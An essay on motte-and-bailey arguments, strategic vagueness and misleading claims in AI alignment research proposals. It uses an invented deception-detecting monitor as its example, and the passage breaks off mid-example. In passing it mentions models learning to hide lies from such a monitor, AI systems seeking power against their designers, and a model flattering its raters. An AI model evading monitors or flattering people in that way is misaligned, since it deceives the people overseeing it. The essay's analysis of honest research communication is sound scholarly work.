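# Strong and modest claims in AI alignment agendas: motte-and-bailey arguments and strategic vagueness

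## What a motte-and-bailey is, and how an alignment agenda can contain one

A motte-and-bailey is a pattern of argument in which someone makes an ambitious claim, defends only a more modest one when a critic objects, and returns to the ambitious claim once the critic has left. Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named it after a type of medieval castle. In AI safety, people use the term to complain that some researchers win money, staff or political support with a large promise about making advanced AI safe, then answer their critics as if they had promised something small.

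AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Much of the research concerns future superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms human experts at almost any cognitive task. In *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the difficulty roughly as follows. People want safe access to the benefits of such systems, but the systems might act on their own in ways that cause humans to lose control of civilisation, and developers have an incentive to build more capable ones before others do.

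An alignment agenda is a programme of research on this problem, with a stated reason why the research would help. For instance, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has an agenda called "control". Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, mentions people who take that word to mean ensuring that an AI does not have the option of causing a catastrophe. Other agendas try to infer a model's motives from its internal computations, or to prove limits on what a system can do. An agenda statement is any text in which a proponent tells others what an agenda will achieve, such as a paper, grant proposal, launch announcement, forum post or talk.

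These statements go to people who want different things from them. A funder comparing the agenda with other uses of the money reasonably asks how much good it would do if everything went well. A recruit has a similar question about the next few years of a career. Policymakers need to know whether a law could rely on the method, and by when. A technical critic, such as a reviewer or a researcher with a rival approach, asks what the experiments support. The best case can be very far from the established result, and an honest proponent can describe both. The problem arises when people treat evidence for the established result as evidence about the best case.

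### Shackel's castle

The motte was a stone tower on a mound. The bailey was the good land around it, enclosed by a ditch or similar barrier. The tower was dark and damp, so nobody lived there by choice. People built it to keep the land. Defenders could beat a few attackers at the ditch. Against a serious force, they withdrew to the tower, waited until the attackers gave up, and returned to the bailey.

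In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a position that its proponent wants but can defend only lightly, and the motte is one that is easy to defend but that the proponent does not much want. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims that contains both. It survives because its adherents assert the strong claim when nobody challenges it and retreat to the modest one when somebody does. The ditch represents the bailey's light defence, which may be enough to stop casual objections without a retreat, so the doctrine can look strong for years to people who have seen it face only those objections.

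Shackel was writing against postmodernist philosophy. His simplest case, which he called a Troll's Truism, is a single ambiguous sentence with an exciting false reading and a dull true one. On his account, some sociologists of science wrote as if there were no external world independent of human beings. After the physicist Alan Sokal exposed this fashion with a hoax article, the literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that of course the world is real, and only the vocabularies we use to describe it are socially constructed. That reply is hard to dispute but much less interesting than the original claim. Shackel found a larger example in Michel Foucault's redefinition of the word "truth", which he exposed by substituting the definition for the word.

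By 2014 other writers had taken up the term, some calling the pattern a fallacy and others strategic equivocation. Shackel objected to both labels. A fallacy is an invalid argument, but someone can hold a doctrine, which is a body of propositions, without arguing for anything. Equivocation means giving one word two meanings where it should keep one. A Troll's Truism works that way, but the adherents of many doctrines just switch from asserting one proposition to asserting another.

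The correction also applies to alignment. "Our method makes models safe" may be an equivocation if the speaker means something much narrower by "safe" than the listener does. But a proponent can also say in one place that a method will keep superintelligent systems under human control, and in another that it lowers an error rate in a small model. These are two different claims, and no word changes meaning between them, so a critic looking for an ambiguous term will not find one.

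Shackel added that a motte-and-bailey doctrine gives people an opportunity to commit fallacies. The crudest is to present arguments for the modest claim as if they supported the strong one. He also held that a doctrine's adherents are open to criticism even when different people voice its two parts, which is not true of a single fallacious argument.

### A speaker who retreats and returns

Most people who use the term today mean something closer to a sequence of moves in an argument than a doctrine. Scott Alexander (2014) popularized this version in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. Someone makes a bold, controversial statement. When challenged, they retreat to an obvious one, claim to have meant that all along, and treat the challenger as silly for objecting. When the argument is over, they go back to making the bold statement.

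One of Alexander's examples is the "singularity". People who predict one may define it as a time when technology has become too different to imagine, and few would deny that technology will get strange. The rest of the time they use the word for an explosion of machine intelligence, a specific scenario that needs far more evidence. Alexander thought the move works because people tend to argue about clouds of related ideas when they should be arguing about particular propositions. The name of a research agenda can easily be such a cloud. It is easier to retreat to a weaker claim when the question is whether interpretability is promising than when it is whether a particular technique will find hidden goals in a model ten times larger.

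The opposite of a motte-and-bailey is weak-manning. A proponent using a motte-and-bailey replaces a weak position with a stronger one that is easier to defend, whereas a critic who weak-mans replaces a strong position with the least defensible thing anyone on the other side has said, which is easier to attack. Two people who know both terms can therefore accuse each other indefinitely without examining what anyone claimed. A later forum post, *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, accepts that the pattern is real, but its author could not recall any discussion that the term had improved and could recall several that it had made worse.

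Part of the trouble, I would guess many participants in such quarrels would agree, is that the accusation slides between Shackel's version and Alexander's.

A critic can support Shackel's charge from texts alone, because it is about a set of claims. Alexander's charge is about how a person behaves over time, so it takes more evidence to support.

### Four conditions for the charge against a person

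Before a critic accuses a particular proponent, four things should hold:

1. The proponent asserted the strong claim.
2. Under challenge, the proponent offered the modest claim as what they had meant all along.
3. The two claims would justify different things, such as a different grant, a different law or a different decision about releasing a model.
4. After the challenge had passed, the proponent asserted the strong claim again with no better defence than before.

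In Alexander's scene, someone asserts the strong claim, says when challenged that they meant the modest one all along, and then returns to the strong one. The requirement that the two claims justify different things comes from the castle metaphor, since a lord would have had no reason to leave his tower if it had been as pleasant as his land. If a funder would give the same amount for either version of a claim, the critic has found little more than loose wording.

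An honest change of mind can at first look like a retreat to the motte. But a researcher who says "I overstated this in March, and I now think it works only on small models" has openly given up the strong claim. She can fairly assert it again later if new experiments answer the objection. If she instead goes quiet, neither admitting the overstatement nor repeating it, a critic cannot know whether she has changed her mind or only retreated, and has to wait and see whether the strong claim comes back.

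Ordinary hedging is not a motte-and-bailey, because the qualifications were in the original statement. Someone who wrote "on the models we tested, this may reduce deception" did not claim to have ended deception, and a critic who reports the sentence as a promise to end deception has invented the strong claim. A hedge deep in an appendix is a weaker defence if the same author wrote an unqualified headline.

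Vagueness is harder to judge, because the same wording can be strategic or can reflect real uncertainty. Early in a project, researchers may not know how much they are claiming, and a sentence like "this could help with alignment" may have no definite strong or modest meaning. Vagueness is strategic when the author leaves a claim imprecise because different audiences will each read into it what suits them. A critic who calls vagueness strategic therefore needs some evidence of the author's reason, such as a precise version that the author had and withheld.

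The conditions also help assess some current uses of the term. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a forum post about AI policy, discusses a complaint by the policy writer Dean W. Ball about the Superintelligence Statement, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Ball saw the statement as a prelude to demanding that global institutions hold a monopoly over the technology. He may have been right, but a prediction that people will make a stronger demand later is not evidence that they have made it and then denied it. The post also credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, with saying openly and fairly consistently that states should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. One can reject this very strong claim outright, but an organisation that keeps asserting it in public has not retreated from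 it.

### How one agenda can make five claims

Suppose that a research group builds a monitor that reads the internal activity of a language model and flags when the model is lying. The group and its results are invented. It could describe the work at any of these strengths:

| Claim | Support it would need | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor works on a small model | An experiment with known lies and a measured error rate | Publication and a follow-up study |
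| It works on current frontier models | Access to those models, and tests on lies that nobody planted | A trial inside an AI company |
| It will keep working on more capable models | A theory or a trend, plus tests on models that have learned to evade it | Several years of funding |
| It is enough to make those models safe | An argument that no serious danger gets past a lie detector | Releasing a model on the strength of it |
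| It will be enough by 2030 | All of the above and a credible schedule | A law or a company plan with that date in it |

Each claim in the table includes the ones above it and adds something, but the additions differ in kind. Extending the claim from a small model to a frontier model mostly takes more experiments, while extending it to models that do not exist yet requires extrapolation. Claiming that lie detection is "enough" is another kind of step, because even a perfect lie detector does nothing about a model that causes harm without lying or one that is mistaken.

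Some made-up probabilities show how little support the first claim can give the last. Suppose the small-model claim is 95% likely to be true, and the further claims, each given the ones before it, have probabilities of 70%, 50%, 20% and 50%. The final claim then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 3.3%. If the group defends its experiment so well that the 95% becomes certainty, the final claim's probability rises only to 3.5%. This illustrates Shackel's crude fallacy, because even a complete defence of the motte adds almost nothing to the case for the bailey. A proponent could fairly reply that a striking result on a small model ought to raise the other probabilities too. Perhaps it should, but the proponent would then need to explain which ones and why, and the small experiment cannot provide that explanation by itself.

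The claim "Our monitor detects deception in language models" is compatible with every row of the table because it doesn't specify a model, error rate or date. A reviewer will probably take it as a summary of the experiment, while a hopeful funder may read much more into it. So far, the claim is only vague and not yet a motte-and-bailey.

In January, the group might tell a funder that the monitor will make the next generation of models safe. In March, a reviewer points out that a model could learn to hide its lies from the monitor, and the group answers that it only ever claimed a result about one small model. In June, its renewal application repeats the January sentence without mentioning evasion. This would be retreat and return, because all four conditions hold, and a critic can date each one. If the June application had instead reported tests on models trained to evade the monitor, the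 group would have been defending the strong claim, even if badly, and the charge would fail.

### What "solving alignment" could mean

The table leaves the word "safe" undefined, though the high-stakes decisions depend on it. Two people can agree about everything a monitor does and still disagree about whether it makes a model "safe". The same goes for the larger promise that an agenda will help to "solve the alignment problem".

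Carlsmith tries to define that phrase using two goals. One is avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. The other is gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Failing on alignment means losing control, and he gives separate names to the different ways of not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but can't safely draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities. They solve it only if they build the agents, keep control, have access to the main benefits and can safely draw out those capabilities.

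Even this last outcome is weaker than what many listeners would take "solved" to mean. Carlsmith lists five further standards that his definition does not require:

- *Safety at all scales*: being able to go on safely to the most powerful AI agents that anyone could ever build.
- *Fully competitive safety*: being able to do so while keeping up with developers who take almost no precautions.
- *Permanent safety*: never facing a loss of control again.
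- *Near-term safety*: avoiding one for the first few decades or so after superintelligence arrives.
- *Complete alignment*: building AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.

Of the things Carlsmith's definition leaves out, near-term safety is the most likely to surprise a policymaker. One developer could solve the alignment problem in his sense when another developer's system had already escaped, and humanity could lose control soon afterwards. The definition also doesn't require an AI to share human values. A superintelligent agent that didn't share them would count as a success if people could safely get it to do its most useful work, though many people would hesitate to call it aligned.

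Carlsmith's own essay is not a motte-and-bailey, because he states the weaker meaning at the outset and so warns readers not to expect permanent safety. He says that a solution in his sense is not enough on its own under heavy competitive pressure, but he thinks it is still worth having because it would give people safe, superintelligent help with the harder standards. The risk comes from a proponent who says "solve" to a funder, lets the funder imagine permanent safety, and offers a definition like Carlsmith's only when a critic asks about other developers.

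A proponent can therefore stretch two parts of an agenda's claim: how far the method will work, and what it would achieve if it worked. A critic who asks only how far it will work may get a precise answer about model sizes and dates and still not know what the proponent is promising the method would achieve.

### Whether the diagnosis is fatal

Shackel called the diagnosis of a motte-and-bailey doctrine "invariably fatal". He thought that once someone has made the diagnosis, people familiar with the doctrine can see that it survived only by switching between its two parts. He may often be right about doctrines whose whole appeal lay in the strong claim.

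As a general rule it is too strong. Exposing the shift does not refute the modest claim, which was always the defensible one. The invented monitor still flags lies in a small model after the critic compares the January, March and June statements. The exposure does show that this proponent did not defend the strong claim when pressed. That claim could still be true, because how well a claim can be defended depends partly on who is defending it, and a colleague with a better grasp of the theory might have succeeded.

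Identifying a motte-and-bailey in an agenda also does not show that its ideas are bad. Most active research has a core of well-supported results surrounded by many conjectures, which researchers need in order to decide what to try next. This is a problem only when someone benefits from the conjectures but defends only the core when challenged.

How much the diagnosis damages an agenda then depends on why people supported it. A funder who wanted a better lie detector for small models still has a reason to renew the grant, but one who paid for a monitor that would make the next generation of models safe does not, at least until somebody supplies a new reason.

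## The view that shifting claims mislead people and proponents are answerable for it

On one view, proponents who win support with a strong claim but will defend only a modest one have misled their supporters and owe them a correction, even if every sentence they wrote was true. For example, if a funder paid for a monitor that was supposed to make the next generation of models safe, and its proponents will defend only a more modest claim, the funder has a reason to stop paying and may also have a complaint.

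Suppose that the group behind the invented monitor chose its words carefully. Its proposal said "Our monitor detects deception in language models", which was true of the one small model it had tested. The next sentence said that undetected deception was the main obstacle to releasing the next generation of models safely, which the group sincerely believed. The funder put the two sentences together and paid for five years of work. The case against the group has four premises:

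1. The funder acted on the strong claim, that the monitor would remove the obstacle.
2. The group could foresee that the funder would read the proposal this way.
3. The group gained from that reading.
4. The modest claim would not have justified the same support. For a result about one small model, the funder would have paid for a follow-up study.

To conclude that the group owes a correction, the critic also needs a moral principle, roughly that people who benefit from a false belief they helped create should correct it when they easily can. Most people accept this in ordinary business. If a seller moved into a house three weeks ago and it hasn't rained since, she can truthfully tell a buyer that the roof hasn't leaked since she moved in, but few buyers would forgive her. The group could easily correct the funder's belief, since it knows exactly what it tested and could explain this in one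 sentence.

The fourth premise limits the duty, because readers often misunderstand proposals and nobody could correct every mistake. If the funder would have paid for five years on the small-model result alone, its misreading made no difference to the grant.

Shifting claims may not mislead the people who read them. An experienced funder, for example, may assume that every proposal exaggerates and discount them all. A critic should therefore find out what the funder believed, perhaps from its announcement of the grant.

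### Why literal truth is a weak defence

The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2012) argued in *Just go ahead and lie* that, all else being equal, deliberately misleading someone is morally no better than lying to them. The group can reply that it told no lies, but on her view it gets no credit for that if it arranged true sentences so that the funder would draw a false conclusion.

Other philosophers disagree. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* compares Saul's case with that of Seana Shiffrin, who argues that lying is wrong in a distinctive way. A critic of an agenda doesn't need to settle that dispute, because misleading a funder could be less bad than lying to it and still bad enough to require a correction. A more serious limitation is that Saul compares lying with deliberate misleading, so her argument doesn't help a critic of a group that misled its funder by accident.

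The group might also say that the funder should have asked. The Prindle Institute's *Why Misleading Is Wrong (but Isn’t Perjury)* discusses US Supreme Court nominees whose careful answers apparently left senators with false beliefs about how they would rule on abortion. It condemns such answers, but adds that an audience bears some responsibility for its own naivety or ignorance. This point has some merit. But listeners could learn very little from anyone if they didn't assume that speakers were trying to be relevant and helpful, so a reader who makes the obvious connection between two sentences is hardly naive.

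How much responsibility the audience bears probably depends on who it is. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, describes a Supreme Court ruling that a witness who gives a literally true but evasive answer has not committed perjury. The Court reasoned that lawyers are trained to notice evasion and can press for a proper answer. A technical reviewer is in a similar position, but a legislator reading a launch announcement is not, and may never get to ask a follow-up question.

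### Messages that a speaker can deny

The first condition for accusing a particular person of a motte-and-bailey was that they had asserted the strong claim. The group in this example only hinted at it, so the accusation doesn't seem to apply.

Camp's work on insinuation helps to close this gap. In Camp's account, an insinuating speaker conveys something risky by saying something harmless, then falls back on the harmless words when someone objects, although everyone present understood the risky message. According to legend, Henry II of England asked in 1170 whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. After Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, was killed, Henry denied that he had meant to incite a murder.

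Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee showed in 2008 why a speaker might prefer to hint. They imagined a driver stopped for a traffic offence who doesn't know whether the police officer takes bribes.

| What the driver does | If the officer is corrupt | If the officer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about money | Gets a ticket | Gets a ticket |
| Openly offers a bribe | Goes free | Faces arrest |
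| Hints at a bribe | Goes free | Gets a ticket |

Let *t* be the loss from a ticket, *a* the loss from an arrest, and *p* the fraction of officers who are corrupt. Ignoring the price of the bribe, the average loss is *t* for staying silent, (1 − *p*)*a* for offering a bribe openly, and (1 − *p*)*t* for hinting at one. Since an arrest is worse than a ticket, hinting has the lowest average loss whenever some officers are corrupt and some are honest.

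A proponent who doesn't know who will read her proposal faces a similar choice. If she promises outright that models will be safe, she will attract a hopeful funder but give a sceptical reviewer something to refute. A modest claim is easier to defend but attracts less money. A vague sentence may win over the funder without giving the reviewer anything to refute, as long as the two don't discuss how they each read it. Proponents therefore have a motive to be vague, though this doesn't show that any of them acted on it.

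Camp quotes Pinker and his co-authors as conceding that deniability in such cases is "really not so plausible after all". She thinks denial still works because the hearer inferred the risky message from unstated assumptions about the speaker and the occasion, which are hard to prove. Another philosopher, Elizabeth Fricker, concluded that nobody can ever hold a speaker responsible for an insinuation. Camp disagrees and would hold speakers responsible if the risky message is the only reasonable interpretation of their words, or if every reasonable interpretation has the same objectionable consequence.

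That last possibility suits vague proposals. A critic may be unable to show whether the group meant that its monitor works on current frontier models, that it will keep working on more capable ones, or that it is enough to make them safe. But all three readings imply that the monitor works on something other than the one small model. If those are the only reasonable readings of the proposal, the group is answerable for at least that claim.

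It still matters whose reading counts as reasonable. Camp describes how early definitions of workplace harassment in US law relied on the company's own norms, so the worse the atmosphere was, the less reasonable it became to take offence. Alignment could have a milder version of this problem. If researchers routinely write "solve" when they mean "make some progress on", a group can say in its defence that any colleague would have understood, and that defence gets stronger as the exaggeration becomes more common. A fairer test is how a reasonable member of the intended audience would have understood the words, which for a grant proposal means a funder.

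### Three grades of fault

A proponent can be answerable for a misleading statement without having behaved very badly. Camp notes that people judge intended harm more severely than harm through neglect. American courts, she adds, have not settled how much a speaker must have intended or known before words count as a criminal threat. For agenda statements, it is useful to separate three grades:

- *Intent to deceive*: the group wanted the funder to believe the strong claim, did not believe it could support that claim, and chose the wording to produce the belief.
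- *Willingness to benefit from a misreading*: the group had no such plan. It then received a letter thanking it for work that would make the next generation of models safe, saw the mistake, and kept quiet.
- *Negligence*: the group never noticed the mistake, but a reasonably careful researcher writing to that funder would have seen it coming.

Only the first of these is deception in the full sense. Willingness to benefit is easier to fall into, because it only requires that nobody correct the misunderstanding. The charge "you misled your funder" can be true at every grade, but "you set out to mislead your funder" is true only at the first. A critic who has established the weaker charge but publishes the stronger one is also shifting between claims.

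### How a retreat protects a claim from refutation

Retreating to the modest claim can also damage research by keeping people from finding out that the strong claim has failed. Maarten Boudry (2011) describes this in *Here be Dragons*, using an account he developed with Johan Braeckman. They define an immunizing strategy as an argument, brought in from outside a belief system, that makes the system more or less invulnerable to criticism or evidence.

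One such strategy is the deflationary revision, which Boudry treats as the same manoeuvre as the retreat to Shackel's motte. When the Second Coming that Jehovah's Witnesses expected in 1873–74 did not happen, they said that Christ had returned invisibly. Freud held that repressed sexual desire caused every neurosis. The neuroses of soldiers after the First World War didn't fit, so he stretched "libido" to cover a general kind of self-love, which kept his theory universal but removed much of its content.

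Suppose the hypothetical monitor fails on a larger model. If the group had plainly claimed it would work there, the failure would refute the claim. But if the group now says it only ever made a claim about the small model, the failure doesn't refute that claim, and the group may give the next funder the same hopeful account of larger models.

Boudry's example of astrologers suggests a way to spot misleading shifts in a claim. When a prediction based on someone's date of birth fails, an astrologer may say that the position of the stars at conception mattered instead, but not mention conception when a prediction seems to come true. A group uses a limitation in much the same way if it acknowledges that models might evade its monitor only when a reviewer raises the danger, and leaves the danger out of everything it sends to funders.

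Claims can shift in this way without anyone planning it. Boudry cites the magician Robert-Houdin, who advised performers never to announce an effect in advance, so that they could finish a failed trick some other way. A psychic who has learnt not to name the effect gets the same protection without any trickery. Researchers could similarly learn which phrases get through review and which win grants. A record of convenient retreats is therefore good evidence that a claim has escaped testing, but much weaker evidence that anyone meant to deceive. Boudry also acknowledges that when someone later weakens a claim, it can be hard to tell whether they are revising it or only clarifying an ambiguity that was there from the start.

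### When the modest version is the public one

In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel "Gabe" Alfour, who campaign for a halt to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), accused many people in AI safety of understating their views in public. They wrote that these people privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped AGI progress, and that continuing meant a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. According to Leahy and Alfour, the same people publicly endorsed weaker measures, such as scaling policies, because they feared that an extreme position would cost them influence.

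Leahy and Gabe called this lying, which they defined as hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe false things, whatever the intention. They also said it had harmed them, because when they argued for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

A commenter on the post objected that most people would call this misleading rather than lying, and added that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, provided she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere.

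If Saul is right, the choice of word matters little for people who set out to mislead. But Leahy and Gabe go well beyond her by treating intentions as irrelevant, which puts careless people in the same class as liars. The minimum-wage example is a good answer to the charge that backing a compromise is dishonest in itself, but it does not fully answer Leahy and Gabe's complaint that the public had formed a false picture of what safety experts thought.

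Most of the argument against the monitor group also applies to this reversed case. A politician may act on the belief that safety experts find continued development acceptable. The experts can foresee this, and they gain access and influence that they might have lost by being candid. One difference is that the campaigner for $15 can give reasons that her listeners can check without knowing what else she wants. If those reasons are good, her listeners get the policy she described, whereas the monitor's funder paid for something the group could not support.

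People have no general duty to publish everything they believe. The duty to correct a false impression seems to begin when the listener is relying partly on the speaker's private opinion. If a minister asks an adviser whether a policy would be enough, and the adviser thinks it would fail, "it's a sensible first step" is misleading even if true. The same duty applies whether an advocate leads with the strong or the modest version of a claim, but it will arise less often for one who leads with the modest version.

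It is less clear how common the concealment was in 2023. Leahy and Gabe relied mostly on private conversations with people they did not name, so readers could not check their numbers. They also took silence about wanting AGI progress to stop as a sign of concealment, but people who did not want it to stop would have been silent too.

### What an outsider can show about intent

*Communication and deniability* points out that speakers can always claim to know their own past intentions better than anyone else does, so audiences may avoid arguing about them. Camp does not think such claims settle the question. Donald Trump, as president, told the FBI director James Comey that he hoped Comey could let go of the investigation of Michael Flynn. Trump's defenders said that he was only expressing a feeling, but Camp counts his clearing the room first as evidence that he meant to apply pressure.

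For an agenda, comparable evidence might be an internal draft with a limitation that someone cut from the funder's copy, and a message explaining why. An email thanking a reviewer for pointing out the limitation, sent a month before a proposal that omits it, would show that the group knew about the limitation but not that they omitted it to deceive.

Indirect wording shows even less. According to a 2026 MIT News report, the philosopher Sam Berstler suggests that deniability is often just a by-product of people's ordinary habits of saving face. A researcher may be vague about the larger promise of her work because grand claims embarrass her.

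An outsider who has only the published statements can therefore often show only negligence. The second premise then becomes that the group *should* have foreseen the misreading. The group still has a duty to correct it, because that duty rests on the funder's reliance and on how easily the group could make the correction. Similarly, a customer who is given too much change by mistake has done nothing wrong, but still has to return the extra once they notice.

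Negligence does not show that a group was dishonest or that its other statements are untrustworthy, since people who write proposals carelessly can still run experiments carefully. A negligence standard needs limits, or researchers would have to guard against every possible reading. It should cover mistakes that a reasonable reader would make from the proponent's own words. It is much harder to apply when the qualifications were lost as other people repeated the claim.

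However, if a critic writes to tell the group that its funder expects the monitor to make models safe, the group can no longer say that it hadn't noticed. It can correct the funder or show that the funder never believed this. If it confirms that the critic was right but accepts renewed funding without saying anything, it is willing to benefit from the misreading, which is worse than negligence. The critic's dated letter would help prove this.

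## The view that loose and changing claims are normal in exploratory research

The case against the monitor group assumed that the group knew what it was claiming and could have explained it in one sentence. Defenders of exploratory research think this is often untrue in a young field. Researchers know what their last experiment measured, but they may lack the concepts to say exactly what the work is for, so they describe the goal loosely and change the description as they learn. If a critic makes them be exact too early, they may commit to the wrong goal.

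Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend this view for neuroscience in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "represents" a face or a sound, and critics want them to define the word precisely or give it up. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply that the word's purpose is to help explain how nervous systems produce perception, memory and decisions, and that nobody yet knows what form a good explanation will take. For example, if you press on your closed eye, you see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that these cells represent light because they already know that the retina is for seeing. Elsewhere in the brain, they often don't know which of the things that affect a cell will matter to the explanation, and they can't find out by defining "represents" more precisely.

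Researchers could easily have chosen the wrong definition of alignment. If they had agreed early on to call a model aligned when human raters approved of its answers, the target would have been precise and measurable, but a model that flattered its raters would have met it.

A commenter on the neuroscience essay asked how scientists will recognise success if they haven't specified the goal. People can often recognise failures first, which partly answers the question. Researchers can agree that a model that flatters users isn't aligned without agreeing on what an aligned model would be like. But Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa don't excuse loose uses of a word that serve only social or professional gain, and critics of alignment agendas mostly complain about such gain.

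### Loose concepts that helped

Immunology developed around the word "self", which no one has defined precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self*, the field had no formal theory until after the Second World War, when "the self" became the foundation of one. The original version held that the body lost any immunity to its own tissues before birth, and that its remaining immunity attacked anything foreign. The historian Ilana Löwy argued in *The Strength of Loose Concepts* (1992) that the vagueness of "self" was useful. Laboratory biologists, chemists and doctors worked in very different ways, and a word that each could interpret a little differently helped them exchange results and form one discipline.

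Immunologists have never settled their definitions, yet few people would conclude that immunology has made no progress. *The pluripotent history of immunology* (Sankaran, 2012) reviews past and present difficulties in defining the discipline, and *Immunology and individuality* still lists "Can one define immunity and immunology?" among the open questions.

However, immunologists also made precise claims using this loose word. Frank Macfarlane Burnet, who introduced the idea of the self into immunology, reasoned that if animals learn early in life which tissues are their own, an animal exposed to foreign cells as an embryo should later accept a graft from the same source. Peter Medawar and his colleagues confirmed this in mice in 1953. The history is therefore better support for tolerating vague words than for tolerating vague claims. It also comes from a field that succeeded, so it can't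 show how many vague words produced nothing useful.

The other standard case is a natural history museum in California, which Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied in 1989. They used the term "boundary object" for something that several groups can each use for their own purposes, and that gives each group the information it needs. The museum's scientists depended on trappers and amateur collectors who had their own reasons for taking part. A dead animal could be income to a trapper and evidence about evolution to a zoologist, and the two could cooperate without agreeing on why it mattered. But this worked because the museum gave its collectors strict instructions about preserving animals and recording where and when they had caught them, so nobody had to guess at those details.

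Pence (2024), in *Putting Ambiguity to Work*, warns that boundary objects are usually literal objects or pieces of knowledge, so extending the idea to a concept such as biodiversity is not straightforward. The same caution applies to "alignment". For more direct evidence about wording, Pence cites Peter McMahan and James Evans, who found that ambiguity in the abstracts of academic articles predicted slightly more engagement from other fields. Pence also cites Benjamin Page, who argued in 1976 that politicians have good reason to be ambiguous because it broadens their support. These are probably much the same effect, since a word that lets a chemist and a doctor each see something of interest can do the same for two funders who want different things.

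Whether ambiguity helps may depend on how much each listener already knows. Pence discusses the philosopher Beckett Sterner's rule that people should use a term with several meanings for joint action if each listener has enough context to choose a reading that is good enough in practice. Researchers at an alignment workshop usually have that context, since they can ask what a colleague means by "safe" and look at her data. The monitor group's funder had less context, with only two sentences of a proposal to interpret.

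### Cannonballs and productive mistakes

The best-known version of this defence in alignment is probably Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes but do not understand orbits. Beth studies how to aim a rocket so that it reaches the Moon. Alfonso thinks a pilot could point it at the Moon and steer.

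Beth can't give Alfonso a better route. She is working on how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it. She thinks Alfonso expects too direct a connection between her mathematics and a rocket design. She admits that the cannonball problem may turn out not to matter, since researchers can't know in advance which questions are important.

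The dialogue explains what MIRI believed about its field but gives little reason to think MIRI was right. Beth looks sensible because readers know that people did reach the Moon using calculus and a theory of gravity. Nobody knows whether MIRI's mathematical problems bear on superintelligence in the same way. Critics have compared the work to trying to make a Moon rocket safe in tenth-century China by studying fire arrows. MIRI's later decision to keep much of its research private made the work harder for outsiders to judge.

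Yudkowsky does not defend vagueness in general. Beth complains about people whose designs are so loosely specified that they can answer any flaw she finds by saying their rocket won't do that. She asks Alfonso for a sketch of a simplified rocket, precise enough that he can't reply "Oh, I didn't mean that" each time someone finds a problem. This is very close to a complaint about retreating to the motte. Beth wants exact claims about simple problems, and asks for patience only about how those problems relate to reaching the Moon.

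Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, is more tolerant. He says he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, yet thinks the field is making progress. He took the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi adds that Copernicus's Sun-centred model at first predicted observations less well than the ancient system it eventually replaced.

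Shimi then goes through several agendas, saying what he doubts about each and what he has learned from it. One is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims to get a model to report what it knows. He disagreed with how its proponents stated the problem and with every proposed solution. He still valued it because it had pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't.

People remember the bad-looking ideas that turned out well, which weakens Shimi's historical examples. He concedes that many ideas that looked like garbage were garbage. A historian can also count an idea as a success if it proved useful for anything, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that help with one particular problem, and Shimi thought they might have only 5 to 15 years. His argument is therefore a good reason to fund a variety of agendas but a much weaker reason to believe in any one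 of them. A proponent can't use it to persuade a funder that her method will work, because Shimi supports such work while expecting that it won't succeed, at least in its present form.

### Lakatos's distinction, and a test for narrowed claims

If claims change, critics need a way to tell useful changes from evasive ones. Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed doing this by judging a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. A programme has a *hard core* of central assumptions that its adherents have decided to keep, and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails.

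Newton's physics shows how this can work well. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the law of gravity and changed a supporting assumption, proposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This protected the theory, but it also let them predict where to look for the planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also didn't match the theory, astronomers tried the same thing and proposed a planet called Vulcan. They never found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

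Lakatos called a change *progressive* if it predicted something new, and he wanted at least some of those predictions to come true. A programme was *degenerating* if its adherents kept adjusting it to fit facts that others had already found. His usual example was Marxism. He thought its followers explained their failed predictions about revolution after the fact, without predicting anything new.

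When proponents of an alignment agenda narrow a claim, the change counts as progress if the narrower claim predicts or enables something new, and as a retreat if it only makes the claim harder to prove wrong.

Imagine two groups that each say their monitor detects lies in language models. Both monitors catch 90% of planted lies in a small model but only 55% in a larger one, and both groups narrow their claims.

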